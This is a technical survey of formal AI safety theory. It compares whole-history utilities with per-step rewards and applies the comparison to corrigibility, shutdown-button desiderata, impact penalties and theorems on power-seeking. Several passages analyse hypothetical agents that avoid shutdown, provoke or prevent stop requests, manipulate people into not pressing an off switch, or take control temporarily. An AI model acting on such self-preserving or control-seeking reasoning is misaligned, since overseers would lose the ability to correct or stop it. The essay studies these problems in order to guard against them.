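# When history-based utilities and per-step rewards diverge in safety formalisms

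## Whole-history utilities and per-step rewards

In AI safety theory, an artificial agent is a system that chooses actions to make a number, its objective, as large as possible. Researchers define that number in two main ways. One is a function that scores the whole course of events, from the agent's first action to its last. The other is a reward at every step, which the agent tries to accumulate. Per-step rewards are the norm in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards by trial and error.

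Formal work on corrigibility and side effects uses both whole-history utilities and per-step rewards. A corrigible agent does not resist correction or shutdown by the people in charge, nor does it try to cause them. Side effects are the damage an agent does to things its objective leaves out. A theorem about either topic holds for the form of objective it assumes, but may not hold for the other. This often matters because, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, most reinforcement learning algorithms accept only one rather narrow kind of per-step reward. Anyone who wants to use a whole-history theorem to train an agent first has to translate the utility into a reward of that kind.

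### Environments, histories and policies

An agent acts in an *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, the full description of the situation. The agent receives an *observation*, which may show only part of the state, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this setup, without a reward, a world model. Its world model stops after a fixed number of turns, n, while other authors let theirs run forever.

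A *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₙ. If the agent observes the state directly, the history lists states instead of observations, and many authors call it a *trajectory*. The agent's *policy* takes the history so far and returns a probability for each available action. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of every full history. Any function that assigns a number to each full history therefore has an expected value under each policy, and can rank policies by that value.

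A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the special case in which the agent sees the state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP is usually defined by its states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution, reward and discount factor. Subramani and colleagues call the first four the environment and the last two the objective. This separation suits translation because the environment must stay the same while the objective changes form.

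Like Skalse and Abate (2024) in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, they also consider only *stationary* policies, which depend on the current state alone. Subramani and colleagues give the practical reason that common algorithms such as Q-learning produce only stationary policies. But if the state doesn't record that someone asked the agent to stop, a stationary policy cannot act on the request one step later.

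### One number at the end, or one at every step

A *whole-history utility* is a function U that assigns one number to each full history. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected U. A 1944 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern provides a classical justification for this form. The theorem shows that preferences between gambles over a finite set of outcomes obey four axioms of rationality exactly when some utility function on the outcomes represents them, with the better gamble having the higher expected utility. Subramani and colleagues observe that the outcomes can be full trajectories. The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting U can be split into per-step rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, use the same form for infinite histories, provided that the expected utility exists.

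A *per-step reward* is a number rₜ that the agent receives at time t. The agent maximises the expected *return*, which is the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ.

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, while a *non-Markovian reward* may also depend on earlier parts of the history.

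Terminology does not reliably show which form an author means. In most of reinforcement learning, "reward function" means a Markov reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term for a map from full histories to numbers, which is a whole-history utility. They note that this usage is non-standard and say that some of their methods need it.

### A robot that stops on request

Take a warehouse robot that should work until someone asks it to stop, and then stop. It works for one step. A request to stop either arrives or does not, and the robot then either stops or continues. That makes four histories, with these utilities:

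| Request | Robot's last action | U |
|---|---|---|
| asked | stops | 1 |
| asked | continues | 0 |
| not asked | continues | 1 |
| not asked | stops | 0 |

Suppose the request comes with probability 0.4, whatever the robot does. A robot that stops only when asked has an expected utility of 1. One that always continues gets 0.6, one that always stops gets 0.4, and one that stops only when not asked gets 0.

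This is a small piece of a *policy ordering*, which ranks all policies from better to worse. Two objectives can have the same best policy but rank the others differently. For example, if the utility of "asked, stops" changes from 1 to 2, stopping only when asked is still the best policy, with an expected utility of 1.4. But always stopping rises to 0.8 and overtakes always continuing, which stays at 0.6.

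Skalse and Abate argue that a reward expresses a task only if it ranks policies correctly. In complex environments nobody finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones that training might produce. Requiring only that the desired policy be optimal would also rule out very little, because any deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some Markov reward.

### What a utility may read

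Two people can agree that an objective is "over histories" and still mean different things, because they let it depend on different facts, so it helps to ask what a utility may take as input.

The narrowest kind of utility depends only on the final state. If that state records only whether the robot is running, such a utility cannot represent the example, because "asked, stops" and "not asked, stops" end in the same state but have different values in the table (1 and 0).

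A wider utility depends on every state along the way, or on every observation. These differ when the agent sees only part of what happens. If the robot mishears a request, the request appears in the sequence of states but not in the sequence of observations. Everitt and Hutter define the human designer's utility as a function of states and the agent's utility as a function of its actions and percepts. To compare them, they replace the designer's utility with its expected value given the agent's actions and percepts.

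A utility function can also take actions as inputs. Suppose the state is just the robot's position. A robot that chooses to stop and one that chooses to continue but whose wheels jam pass through the same states, so only a utility function that depends on actions can assign them different values.

None of these sequences contain facts about what the agent *could* have done. Skalse and Abate call tasks that depend on such facts *modal*, such as the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. Suppose two robots work all day without anyone asking them to stop, and one has a working stop button while the other's button has a cut wire. Unless the state description includes the wire, their histories match, so every whole-history utility scores them equally, however strongly the designer prefers the one with the working button.

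Whole-history utilities, though general, also cannot express some goals that depend on probabilities across histories. Subramani and colleagues consider the goal of making some trajectory happen with at least a threshold probability, with no extra credit for exceeding it. No function of single trajectories has an expected value that ranks policies this way, because a function that favours the trajectory keeps rewarding extra probability past the threshold.

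A reward can account for what the agent could have done by including a number calculated from the environment's transition probabilities. A reward whose formula uses those probabilities is *dynamics-dependent*. Suppose the robot receives a penalty equal to the drop in its chance of getting back to its charging dock. Parking a crate in a doorway then incurs no penalty in a warehouse with two doors, but the full penalty in a warehouse with one.

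Within either building, the cost is a fixed function of state and action, like any Markov reward. But its values depend on the building, so a theorem that fixes one reward and then ranges over all environments does not cover it.

### From rewards to utilities, and the way back

Every per-step reward defines a whole-history utility U, where U(h) is the return that the agent collects along the history h. For histories of fixed length, Armstrong and O'Rourke construct U in a footnote by adding up the rewards after each observation, whether each reward depends on the entire history so far or only on the latest observation. For infinite histories, Everitt and Hutter list the discounted sum of rewards as one of the many utilities an agent might have. If the discount factor γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds some bound M in size, this sum is well defined and never exceeds M/(1 − γ) in size. Since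 U equals the return on every history, the two have the same expected value under every policy and therefore rank policies the same way.

Converting a whole-history utility back into per-step rewards is harder. A return is a sum, and each term can depend only on the information available to the reward at that step. If the robot's first reward depends only on whether the request came, and its second only on the action, the return is g(request) + γk(action) for some functions g and k. To match the table, γk(stop) would have to exceed γk(continue) by 1 after a request and fall short of it by 1 when no request came, so no choice of g and k works.

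Letting the second reward also depend on the request removes the obstacle, and amounts to adding memory to the state. The reward is then 1/γ when the action fits the request and 0 otherwise, and the return reproduces the table exactly.

Adding memory to the state does not always make it possible to translate a whole-history utility into per-step rewards. Suppose an endless history scores 1 if the robot never enters the stairwell and 0 if it ever does. If a policy enters with probability ε at each step, then for any ε above zero the robot almost surely enters eventually, so all these policies tie at 0, while the policy with ε = 0 scores 1. But the expected discounted sum of bounded Markov rewards varies continuously with ε, so if every policy with ε above zero ties, the policy with ε = 0 must tie with them. Such rewards therefore cannot reproduce the utility's ordering, which ranks ε = 0 above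 the rest.

Subramani and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters the stairwell". It can express some policy orderings that neither Markov rewards nor rewards with a finite memory can express. The stairwell example, however, depends on the history being infinite. Over n steps the score is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is continuous in ε, and a reward with a memory of whether the robot has entered the stairwell can reproduce it.

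### Five desiderata for corrigibility, and what impact penalties are for

Much of the corrigibility literature goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which reduces the subject to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes a first action a₁, makes an observation o that reveals whether the programmers pressed the button, and takes a final action a₂. Its utility is a function U(a₁, o, a₂). The robot example is this model with only one possible first action.

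The programmers start with a utility U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a utility U_S that favours shutting down. The task is to combine them into a U that meets five desiderata:

1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
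4. U gives the agent reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

The robot's four utilities bear on the first and fifth desiderata. The second and third apply only once the robot can affect the request. If it has a loudspeaker that could drown out the request, it gains nothing from using it under the original table, because it can reach a utility of 1 either way. Under the altered table, where stopping on request is worth 2, the robot does better if the request comes, so it would gain by provoking one. That violates the third desideratum, although the best response to a request has not changed.

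Soares and colleagues note that U_S can no longer depend on the final action alone once the agent can build other agents. To meet the fourth desideratum, it must also depend on the first action, since the agent may have used that action to build a helper that ignores the button.

None of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined met all five. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) constructs an agent and proves that it meets all five in a large class of environments that excludes hostile ones. Holtman also mentions a case in which an agent satisfies every item on the list but is still less corrigible than one would like, so the list is best read as a minimum. It remains the common reference point, and Nayebi (2026) restates it before building on it.

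An *impact penalty* addresses a different risk, that the designer's reward leaves something out and the agent ruins that thing before anyone can correct the reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment. The penalty lowers the agent's reward when it changes the world, or its own options, relative to a *baseline* such as the world as it would be had the agent never acted. The aim is that the agent can still achieve the corrected reward once it receives it.

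### Which form the founding papers use

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea of making an agent indifferent to some event. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible world, and Armstrong groups worlds that share a history up to the event. A possible world includes more than the agent observes, but it determines a complete history, so the proposal belongs with whole-history utilities. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) also defines utilities over worlds. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the utility function's input to the agent's observations and actions.

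*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) is easy to misclassify because its "history-based agents" do not have history-based utilities. In the paper's general setting, the policy and the environment may both depend on the whole history, but the reward is a number between 0 and 1, extracted from the latest observation alone and discounted in the ordinary way.

Holtman notes that Soares and colleagues score the entire run, whereas Holtman scores the immediate effect of each action and adds up the discounted results. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because Holtman stipulates that every world state contains a complete record of the states before it, so the per-step reward can depend on the whole past. Holtman's reward does so by using different formulas depending on whether a button has not been pressed, has just been pressed or was pressed earlier.

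Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner and colleagues, is an impact penalty on actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. It is defined in a standard MDP, with a reward for each state-action pair, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still defines it that way. The penalty is calculated from estimates of what the agent could achieve from its current state, so a per-step reward can depend, through the MDP's dynamics, on facts about what could happen.

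| Work | What receives a score | Form | Dynamics-dependent objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2010 (indifference) | a possible world, including its history | whole-history utility | yes |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke (indifference) | a full history of observations and actions | whole-history utility | in some of the methods |
| Soares and colleagues (shutdown button) | a triple of action, observation, action | whole-history utility | yes |
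| Orseau and Armstrong (interruptibility) | each observation | per-step reward | no |
| Holtman (corrigibility layer) | each move between world states that record their own past | per-step reward | yes |
| Turner and colleagues (attainable utility preservation) | each pair of state and action | per-step reward | yes |

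## Which kinds of safety result carry over unchanged

Every per-step reward defines a utility over whole histories, but not every such utility comes from a per-step reward. For many theorems, this is enough to determine whether the result carries over, without constructing a reward.

Some safety properties, such as "the best policy leaves the stop button alone", depend only on how an objective ranks the agent's available policies. If the environment and those policies are held fixed, whether a theorem about such a property carries over depends on whether the theorem is that the property holds for every objective, some objective, no objective or most objectives.

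| Proved | What follows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every utility has X | Every reward has X | Each reward's return is one of the utilities |
| Some reward has X | Some utility has X | That reward's return is a utility with X |
| No utility has X | No reward has X | A reward with X would supply a utility with X |
| No reward has X | Nothing about utilities | A utility with X may match no reward |
| Most utilities have X | Nothing about rewards | The rewards may all be among the exceptions |
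| Most rewards have X | Nothing about utilities | The rewards may be a tiny share of the utilities |

Holtman's corrigibility theorem is a "some reward" result. For each environment in a certain class, it gives a per-step reward with which an agent meets all five desiderata, so some whole-history utility also works in that environment. Because the reward depends on the environment's dynamics, the theorem does not supply a single reward or utility that works for the whole class.

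No history-based utility can express the goal of reaching a threshold probability for some trajectory, so no per-step reward can express it either, whatever its memory or discount factor.

Results of the form "no reward can do X" are easy to overstate. A reward that adds one term for the request and another for the last action cannot reproduce the warehouse robot's four utilities, but a utility over whole histories can assign them directly. Alex Turner's impossibility result for corrigibility has the same form, so by itself it doesn't rule out any utility outside the class of rewards it covers.

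### What has to stay fixed

A result that holds for every utility can still fail if the set of policies changes along with the objective. For finite histories, every whole-history utility has an optimal policy that never randomises, provided that policies can use memory. Suppose a robot drives through the same junction twice and earns a reward of 1 if it turns a different way the second time. With memory, it can turn left and then right and earn 1. Under a stationary policy, its choice can depend only on the current state, which is the same on both passes. Without randomising, it then turns the same way twice and earns 0. Tossing a coin at each pass earns 1/2 on average, so the best stationary policy has to randomise.

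The rewards must also belong to the set of utilities that the theorem covers. For example, a result about every utility over observation histories does not cover a reward that depends on actions.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves an "every utility" theorem for which this matters. The agent moves through a finite decision tree and gets utility only from the final outcome. Each option makes available a set of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If option A's set contains all of option B's lotteries and every slight variation on them, then every utility function favours A, except one that values all outcomes equally. The proof takes the best lottery available under B and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The new lottery is still available under A and has higher expected utility.

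The theorem also holds for any reward that comes only at the end and depends only on the final outcome. It doesn't carry over directly to rewards the agent collects along the way, because their sum is not a function of the final outcome unless the outcome includes the whole history. But if outcomes are full histories of actions and observations, no history that begins with A also begins with B. The two sets of lotteries then have nothing in common, so the theorem is still true but its condition never holds.

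### The permutation argument

The best-known "most" results in AI safety concern *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as staying switched on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves versions of it for finite MDPs with a reward for each state.

In the main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two states. The agent can stay in either state of the right room, but in only one state of the left room.

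If a reward makes going left strictly better than going right, we can pair each left-hand state with a matching right-hand state and swap their rewards. The agent can then earn on the right whatever it could earn on the left before. On the left, it can earn at most what the right used to offer, which was less. Going right is therefore strictly better under the swapped reward.

Swapping twice restores the original reward, so no two rewards turn into the same one, and each reward favouring left has its own partner favouring right. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rewards made by reshuffling the same numbers over the states an *orbit*. "Most" in the theorem means that in every orbit, at least as many rewards strictly favour right as strictly favour left.

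The proof requires the right-hand side to contain a copy of the left-hand side. Turner and colleagues check this using f(s), the number of times a policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is Σ f(s)R(s). The right contains a copy of the left if swapping pairs of states turns every list of f(s) values available on the left into one available on the right. The agent must also have no other way into either room. Under these conditions, the result holds for every discount factor.

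Another theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run, where temporary rewards don't affect the average. If such an agent can reach several states where it could stay forever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. Since an MDP often represents shutdown as a state with no exit, Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available.

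The original proofs guarantee only "at least half". Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure for the fork to at least three-quarters of every orbit. The agent can stay forever in any of four states (shutdown, one on the left and two on the right), and if their rewards all differ, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the reshufflings.

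Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power, written POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the best return available from state s, and the expectation is over a distribution of rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

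The action that leads to more POWER is not always the one that is optimal under most rewards. In one of the paper's examples, an action leading to a POWER of 3/4 is optimal with probability only 1/3, while one leading to a POWER of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

### The same count over three kinds of objective

Turner later found that the tendency to keep options open is moderate for rewards on states, strong for utilities over observation histories, and absent for utilities over histories of actions and observations. A small example is enough to verify this.

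An agent first chooses whether to live or die. If it dies, its screen stays black forever. If it lives, it can make the screen red or blue at each of n later steps. In either case it has two buttons at every step, but they have no effect after death.

For *observation histories*, one history is all black and 2ⁿ are coloured. There are (2ⁿ + 1)! ways to assign 2ⁿ + 1 different utilities to these histories. The highest utility goes to the black history in 1/(2ⁿ + 1) of the assignments, so survival is optimal in the other 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1). With n = 1, there are three histories and six assignments, and survival is optimal in four of them.

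*Action-observation histories* also include the sequence of buttons pressed. After death there are still 2ⁿ button sequences, and each is a separate history even though the screen is always black. The agent has 2ⁿ histories if it stays alive, too, so the highest-utility history is equally likely to be one where it lives or one where it dies.

*Rewards on states* assign just three numbers, one each to black, red and blue. If the agent can stay on red or blue forever, its best option while alive is to stay on the one with the higher reward. Dying is better only if black has the highest reward of the three, which happens in a third of the assignments. This is true for average reward and for discounted reward at any γ above 0.

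| What the objective reads | Share favouring survival | n = 1 | n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Observation history | 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1) | 2/3 | 512/513 |
| Action-observation history | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each of these classes contains the one above it. The return from a reward on states is a utility over observation histories, which is in turn a utility over action-observation histories that ignores the actions. As the class widens, the share at n = 9 rises from 2/3 to 512/513 and then drops to 1/2, so a share found for one class does not carry over to a wider or narrower one.

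This is because the narrower classes have far fewer dimensions than the wider ones that contain them. With n = 9, a utility over observation histories consists of 513 independent numbers, while a reward on states has only three. A property that holds for nearly all points in a 513-dimensional space may hold for any fraction of the points, including none, in a three-dimensional subset of it.

The share falls from 512/513 to 2/3 because the reward is restricted to the current state, not because it is given at each step. A per-step reward that can depend on the whole observation history can reproduce any of the 513-number utilities by assigning the entire utility to the last step, so the share over those utilities remains 512/513.

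Adding memory to the state so that a translation works can make a "some reward" result hold and, at the same time, make a "most rewards" result fail. For example, adding a log of the agent's button presses gives the dead branch as many final states as the live one, so rewards on these larger states favour each branch equally often. Two thirds of the old rewards, which ignore the log, still favour survival, but they are now a small fraction of the larger class.

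The log has to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent dies, which ordinary records don't do. For example, a security camera would film a destroyed robot lying still, whatever the robot might have chosen to do next.

Even within one class of objectives, what is true of "most" objectives can depend on how likely each one is. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which option a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose, if all we know is that the distribution treats outcomes symmetrically, rules out no utility function and ignores agents that value everything equally. The proof compares two options over four outcomes. One lets the agent exclude an outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

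An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers to exclude that outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Both preferences hold whichever outcome is singled out. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and treating all outcomes symmetrically doesn't settle that.

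Tarsney thinks that even agents that care about their own actions might tend to seek power, because with no information about an agent, an aversion to seeking power seems no more likely than an attraction to it. That is plausible if preferences about actions are added to preferences about outcomes. But in the screen example, where every action-observation history has its own utility, the tendency disappears.

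### Whether history utilities are empty

A separate dispute is whether saying that an agent maximises a utility over histories predicts anything. It began with a 2017 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Steven Byrnes recounts in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for a mushroom one, another to go back to pineapple, and so on. If the customer cares about which pizza arrives in the end, these swaps waste money by the customer's own standards. Yudkowsky argued that agents that avoid such losses behave as if they were maximising a utility.

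Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that if preferences can be about whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any deterministic policy, let U be 1 for histories in which every action follows the policy and 0 for all others. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises the U defined by its twitching policy. Byrnes similarly explains the customer's behaviour by supposing that the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

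In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah but found the issue more complex. He later lost confidence in the two definitions the post relied on. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the logic of Shah's argument but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) also argues that coherence pushes agents towards pursuing goals, even if it doesn't guarantee that they will.

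Shah's point is a "some utility" result, so it does not automatically carry over to rewards. It does hold for rewards that can depend on actions, because a policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for each action it prescribes. It fails for rewards that depend only on states. In the screen example, no such reward makes alternating between red and blue strictly better than everything else, because staying on the better colour is always at least as good. An agent that alternates is therefore either indifferent between the colours or not maximising a reward on states, so the claim that an agent maximises such a reward is not empty.

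Shah's point is also consistent with the power-seeking theorems. Shah needs only one example of a utility over observation histories that favours death. With n = 9, such a utility exists, though only one in 513 assignments favours death. Over action-observation histories, however, both arguments lead to the same conclusion, because every behaviour has some utility that fits it and a random utility doesn't favour survival.

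A common reply to Shah is that realistic objectives depend only on certain features of the world, rather than assigning a separate number to every history. For example, a game-playing agent might receive a weighted sum of the iron and coal it has stored as its reward. Reshuffling its objective then means swapping those two weights, not the rewards of millions of unrelated states. If both weights are positive, the agent has a reason to stay alive and gather both before and after the swap. If both are negative, it has a reason to throw its stores away in either case.

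Restricting an objective to features can strengthen or weaken the tendency. Suppose the left-hand room has two green resting places and the right-hand room has one red and one blue. If each place has its own reward, half of the possible reward assignments favour the right-hand room. If the reward depends only on colour, two-thirds do. But in the screen example, a reward that depends only on "alive" or "dead" cuts the share favouring survival from two-thirds to half. So the reply is right that the choice of features makes objectives over histories informative, but the tendency then depends on the features, and the share has to be recalculated for each set.

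### Corrigibility and preferences about more than the future state

Byrnes wants to use the freedom that Shah pointed out. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argues that corrigibility is at odds with caring only about the state of the world after a plan is over, and especially long after. An agent could satisfy "the humans will end up in control" by taking control now and handing it back much later, but this would violate "the humans will remain in control". Byrnes proposes an agent that rates each plan both on how many paperclips it will eventually produce and on how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control, then combines the two ratings.

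If Byrnes is right that no utility over final states is corrigible, then neither is any reward that comes only at the end and depends only on the final state. His claim does not rule out corrigible per-step rewards, which can depend on who is in control at each step. One commenter on Byrnes's post says that "the humans are in control at every future step" is simply a preference over future states.

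That is close to being a reward on states, but a sum of such rewards permits trade-offs. Suppose a plan lasts ten steps and each step with humans in control is worth 1. If the agent leaves people alone, there is a 60 per cent chance that they keep control throughout, and otherwise they lose it at once, so the expected total is 6. If the agent takes control for three steps and then reliably gives it back, the total is 7, so the sum favours taking control. A whole-history utility of 1 if humans never lose control and 0 otherwise gives 0.6 for leaving people alone and 0 for taking over. This utility matches "remain in control" much better, and a per-step reward can reproduce it only with a record of past lapses.

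Another commenter points out that earlier formal work, including the 2015 paper on the shutdown button, already scored histories. Byrnes accepted this correction for the work on indifference, but still thinks that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect powerful AI to care only about the long-term future. The researchers who failed to meet all five desiderata could already score histories instead of final states, so scoring histories can't be sufficient by itself.

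Another objection is that preferences over trajectories are still preferences about consequences, and that Turner found they lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. The screen example shows that the effect on power-seeking depends on what the trajectories record. The share of randomly picked utilities that favour survival rises to 512/513 if trajectories contain only observations, but falls to 1/2 if they also contain actions. Because both figures describe random utilities, neither is evidence about a utility that someone designed for corrigibility.

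The same commenter's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose an agent would rather turn off than stay on if someone presses its off switch, but likes it best when nobody presses it. The agent then has a reason to manipulate people into not pressing it. People want the press to *cause* the shutdown, which depends on what would happen if they pressed. A whole-history utility can't express this when the history doesn't record whether the switch works, as with the two robots whose histories match although one has a cut wire.

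The commenter who called human control at every step a preference over future states also asks Byrnes to write "the humans remain in control" as a mathematical function for a toy environment, which would expose conflicts between the two ratings. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to formalise such concepts, and that the post was meant to rebut a claim that the approach is doomed, not to show that it works. Byrnes also reports growing somewhat more sceptical of the approach since the post. The post gives a reason to look beyond final states, but it doesn't provide an objective that could be translated.

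### Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems

Even a correct count may be weak evidence about the agents people will build. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges, and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he develops three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues.

One objection is that the theorems support the wrong premise. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue their goals far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains at most why such an agent would be hard to stop, not why it would want to disempower anyone. The theorems measure power as the ability to achieve one's own goals, which an agent devoted to helping people would also want. Keeping options open also doesn't obviously favour disempowering humans,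 because a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

Turner and colleagues present the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at others' expense as a conjecture, and they acknowledge that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Thorstad also objects that a trivial change reverses the result. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and by the same theorem most rewards favour entering it. In the screen example, replacing the black state with eight such states cuts the share of rewards that favour staying out from 2/3 to 1/5.

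Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat the Dreamland states as one because they are so similar, then counting states was never a good way to predict its behavior.

One way to take the second option is to count features instead of states. If the reward depends only on whether the screen is red, the screen is blue, or the agent is in Dreamland, the eight states count as one and the share returns to 2/3. But the theorem doesn't determine which features a trained agent would care about, so this reply to the Dreamland case adds an assumption that needs its own evidence.

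The most direct objection to "most" is that an agent acts on its own values, not on reshuffled versions of them. Thorstad imagines an agent at the fork that values shutdown at 3, the left-hand room at up to 2 and the right-hand room at up to 1, so it shuts itself down. Most reshufflings of its values would make it act differently, but this matters only if the agent could easily have had those other values.

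Thorstad considers a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values the person assigns to these two acts produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes creates more reshufflings that favour crime without making crime more likely. Training, like upbringing, may make some assignments of values far more probable than others.

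Turner and colleagues anticipated the problem. They note that "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers try to specify good rewards. They reply that good rewards may still be hard to find. Tarsney, responding to Thorstad's earlier paper, defends instrumental convergence as partly true and thinks it predicts more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. But Tarsney does not argue that the goals of actual AI systems will resemble random ones.

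The most direct reply to Thorstad's objections predates them and comes from a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that this theorem replaces the set of all reshuffled rewards with the set of goals compatible with an agent's training. Krakovna and Kramar argue that an agent that learns a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers the charge that the theorems ignore training altogether, but it leaves open how probable each compatible goal is. Thorstad also expects many of the objections to apply to later theorems built on the same model.

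Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, which would weaken any inference from optimal policies to trained ones. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

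## Testing whether a suitable per-step reward exists

Whether a per-step reward can replace a whole-history utility depends mostly on how much of the utility the reward must preserve. The weakest requirement is that the best policy stays the best, and if that policy is deterministic and stationary, some Markov reward meets this requirement. To build one, Skalse and Abate list the approved actions for each state, then assign a reward of 0 to approved actions and −1 to all others. The optimal policies are exactly those that take approved actions in every state they visit. However, the designer must already know the right action in every state.

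Even this weak requirement can't always be met. Under a Markov reward, whether an action is optimal in one state can't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in another, so no Markov reward makes the optimal policies exactly those that always go in the same direction. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, so is going north in one square and east in the next. Nor can a Markov reward make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if random play is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

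Ranking all policies correctly is a much stricter requirement. Suppose a robot repeatedly passes through three aisles in a fixed order, and in each aisle it either gives way to people or doesn't. It has 8 deterministic stationary policies, which can be ranked without ties in 8! = 40,320 ways. Under a Markov reward, each policy's value is a sum of three numbers, one per aisle. The ranking depends only on which action is better in each aisle (8 possibilities), how the aisles are ordered by importance (6), and whether the most important aisle outweighs the other two together (2). Markov rewards can therefore produce only 96 of the rankings, or one in 420.

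Nobody would want most of those 40,320 rankings, so the count doesn't show that useful tasks usually lack a suitable per-step reward. We need a test to find out whether a particular utility has one.

### The exchange test

Take a state that the agent can reach at the same time t by two different pasts, p and q, and take two possible continuations from that state, x and y. Write U(p, x) for the utility of p followed by x. Under a Markov reward, the return on this history is g(p) + γᵗk(x), where g(p) is the discounted reward collected before time t and k(x) is the return on x, counted from t. Swapping the two continuations leaves the total over both histories unchanged:

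U(p, x) + U(q, y) = U(p, y) + U(q, x).

If this equation fails for any choice of pasts and continuations, no Markov reward has a return equal to U.

For the warehouse robot, let p be "asked", q be "not asked", x be "stops" and y be "continues". The left side of the equation is 1 + 1 = 2 and the right side is 0 + 0 = 0, so the utility fails the test. Adding one bit to the state to record whether someone asked fixes this, because the two pasts then lead to different states and the equation no longer applies to them.

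The same calculation applies to any objective that switches from a normal utility U_N to a shutdown utility U_S when someone presses a button. If the state doesn't record the press, the equation becomes U_S(x) − U_S(y) = U_N(x) − U_N(y) for every pair of continuations. The two utilities could then differ only by a constant, so switching between them would not change what the agent should do next. Holtman's world states record their own past, so two different pasts never lead to the same state, and every utility passes the test.

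For histories of fixed length, passing the test at every state and time is also sufficient for a suitable reward to exist, provided that the reward may depend on time. U then splits at each step into a part for the past and a part for the future, and the past's part changes by an amount that depends only on the latest transition. For a reward that uses the same formula at all times, comparisons between pasts of different lengths must also show that each extra step of delay shrinks the advantage of x over y by the same factor γ. Adding two rewards with different discount factors can break this condition.

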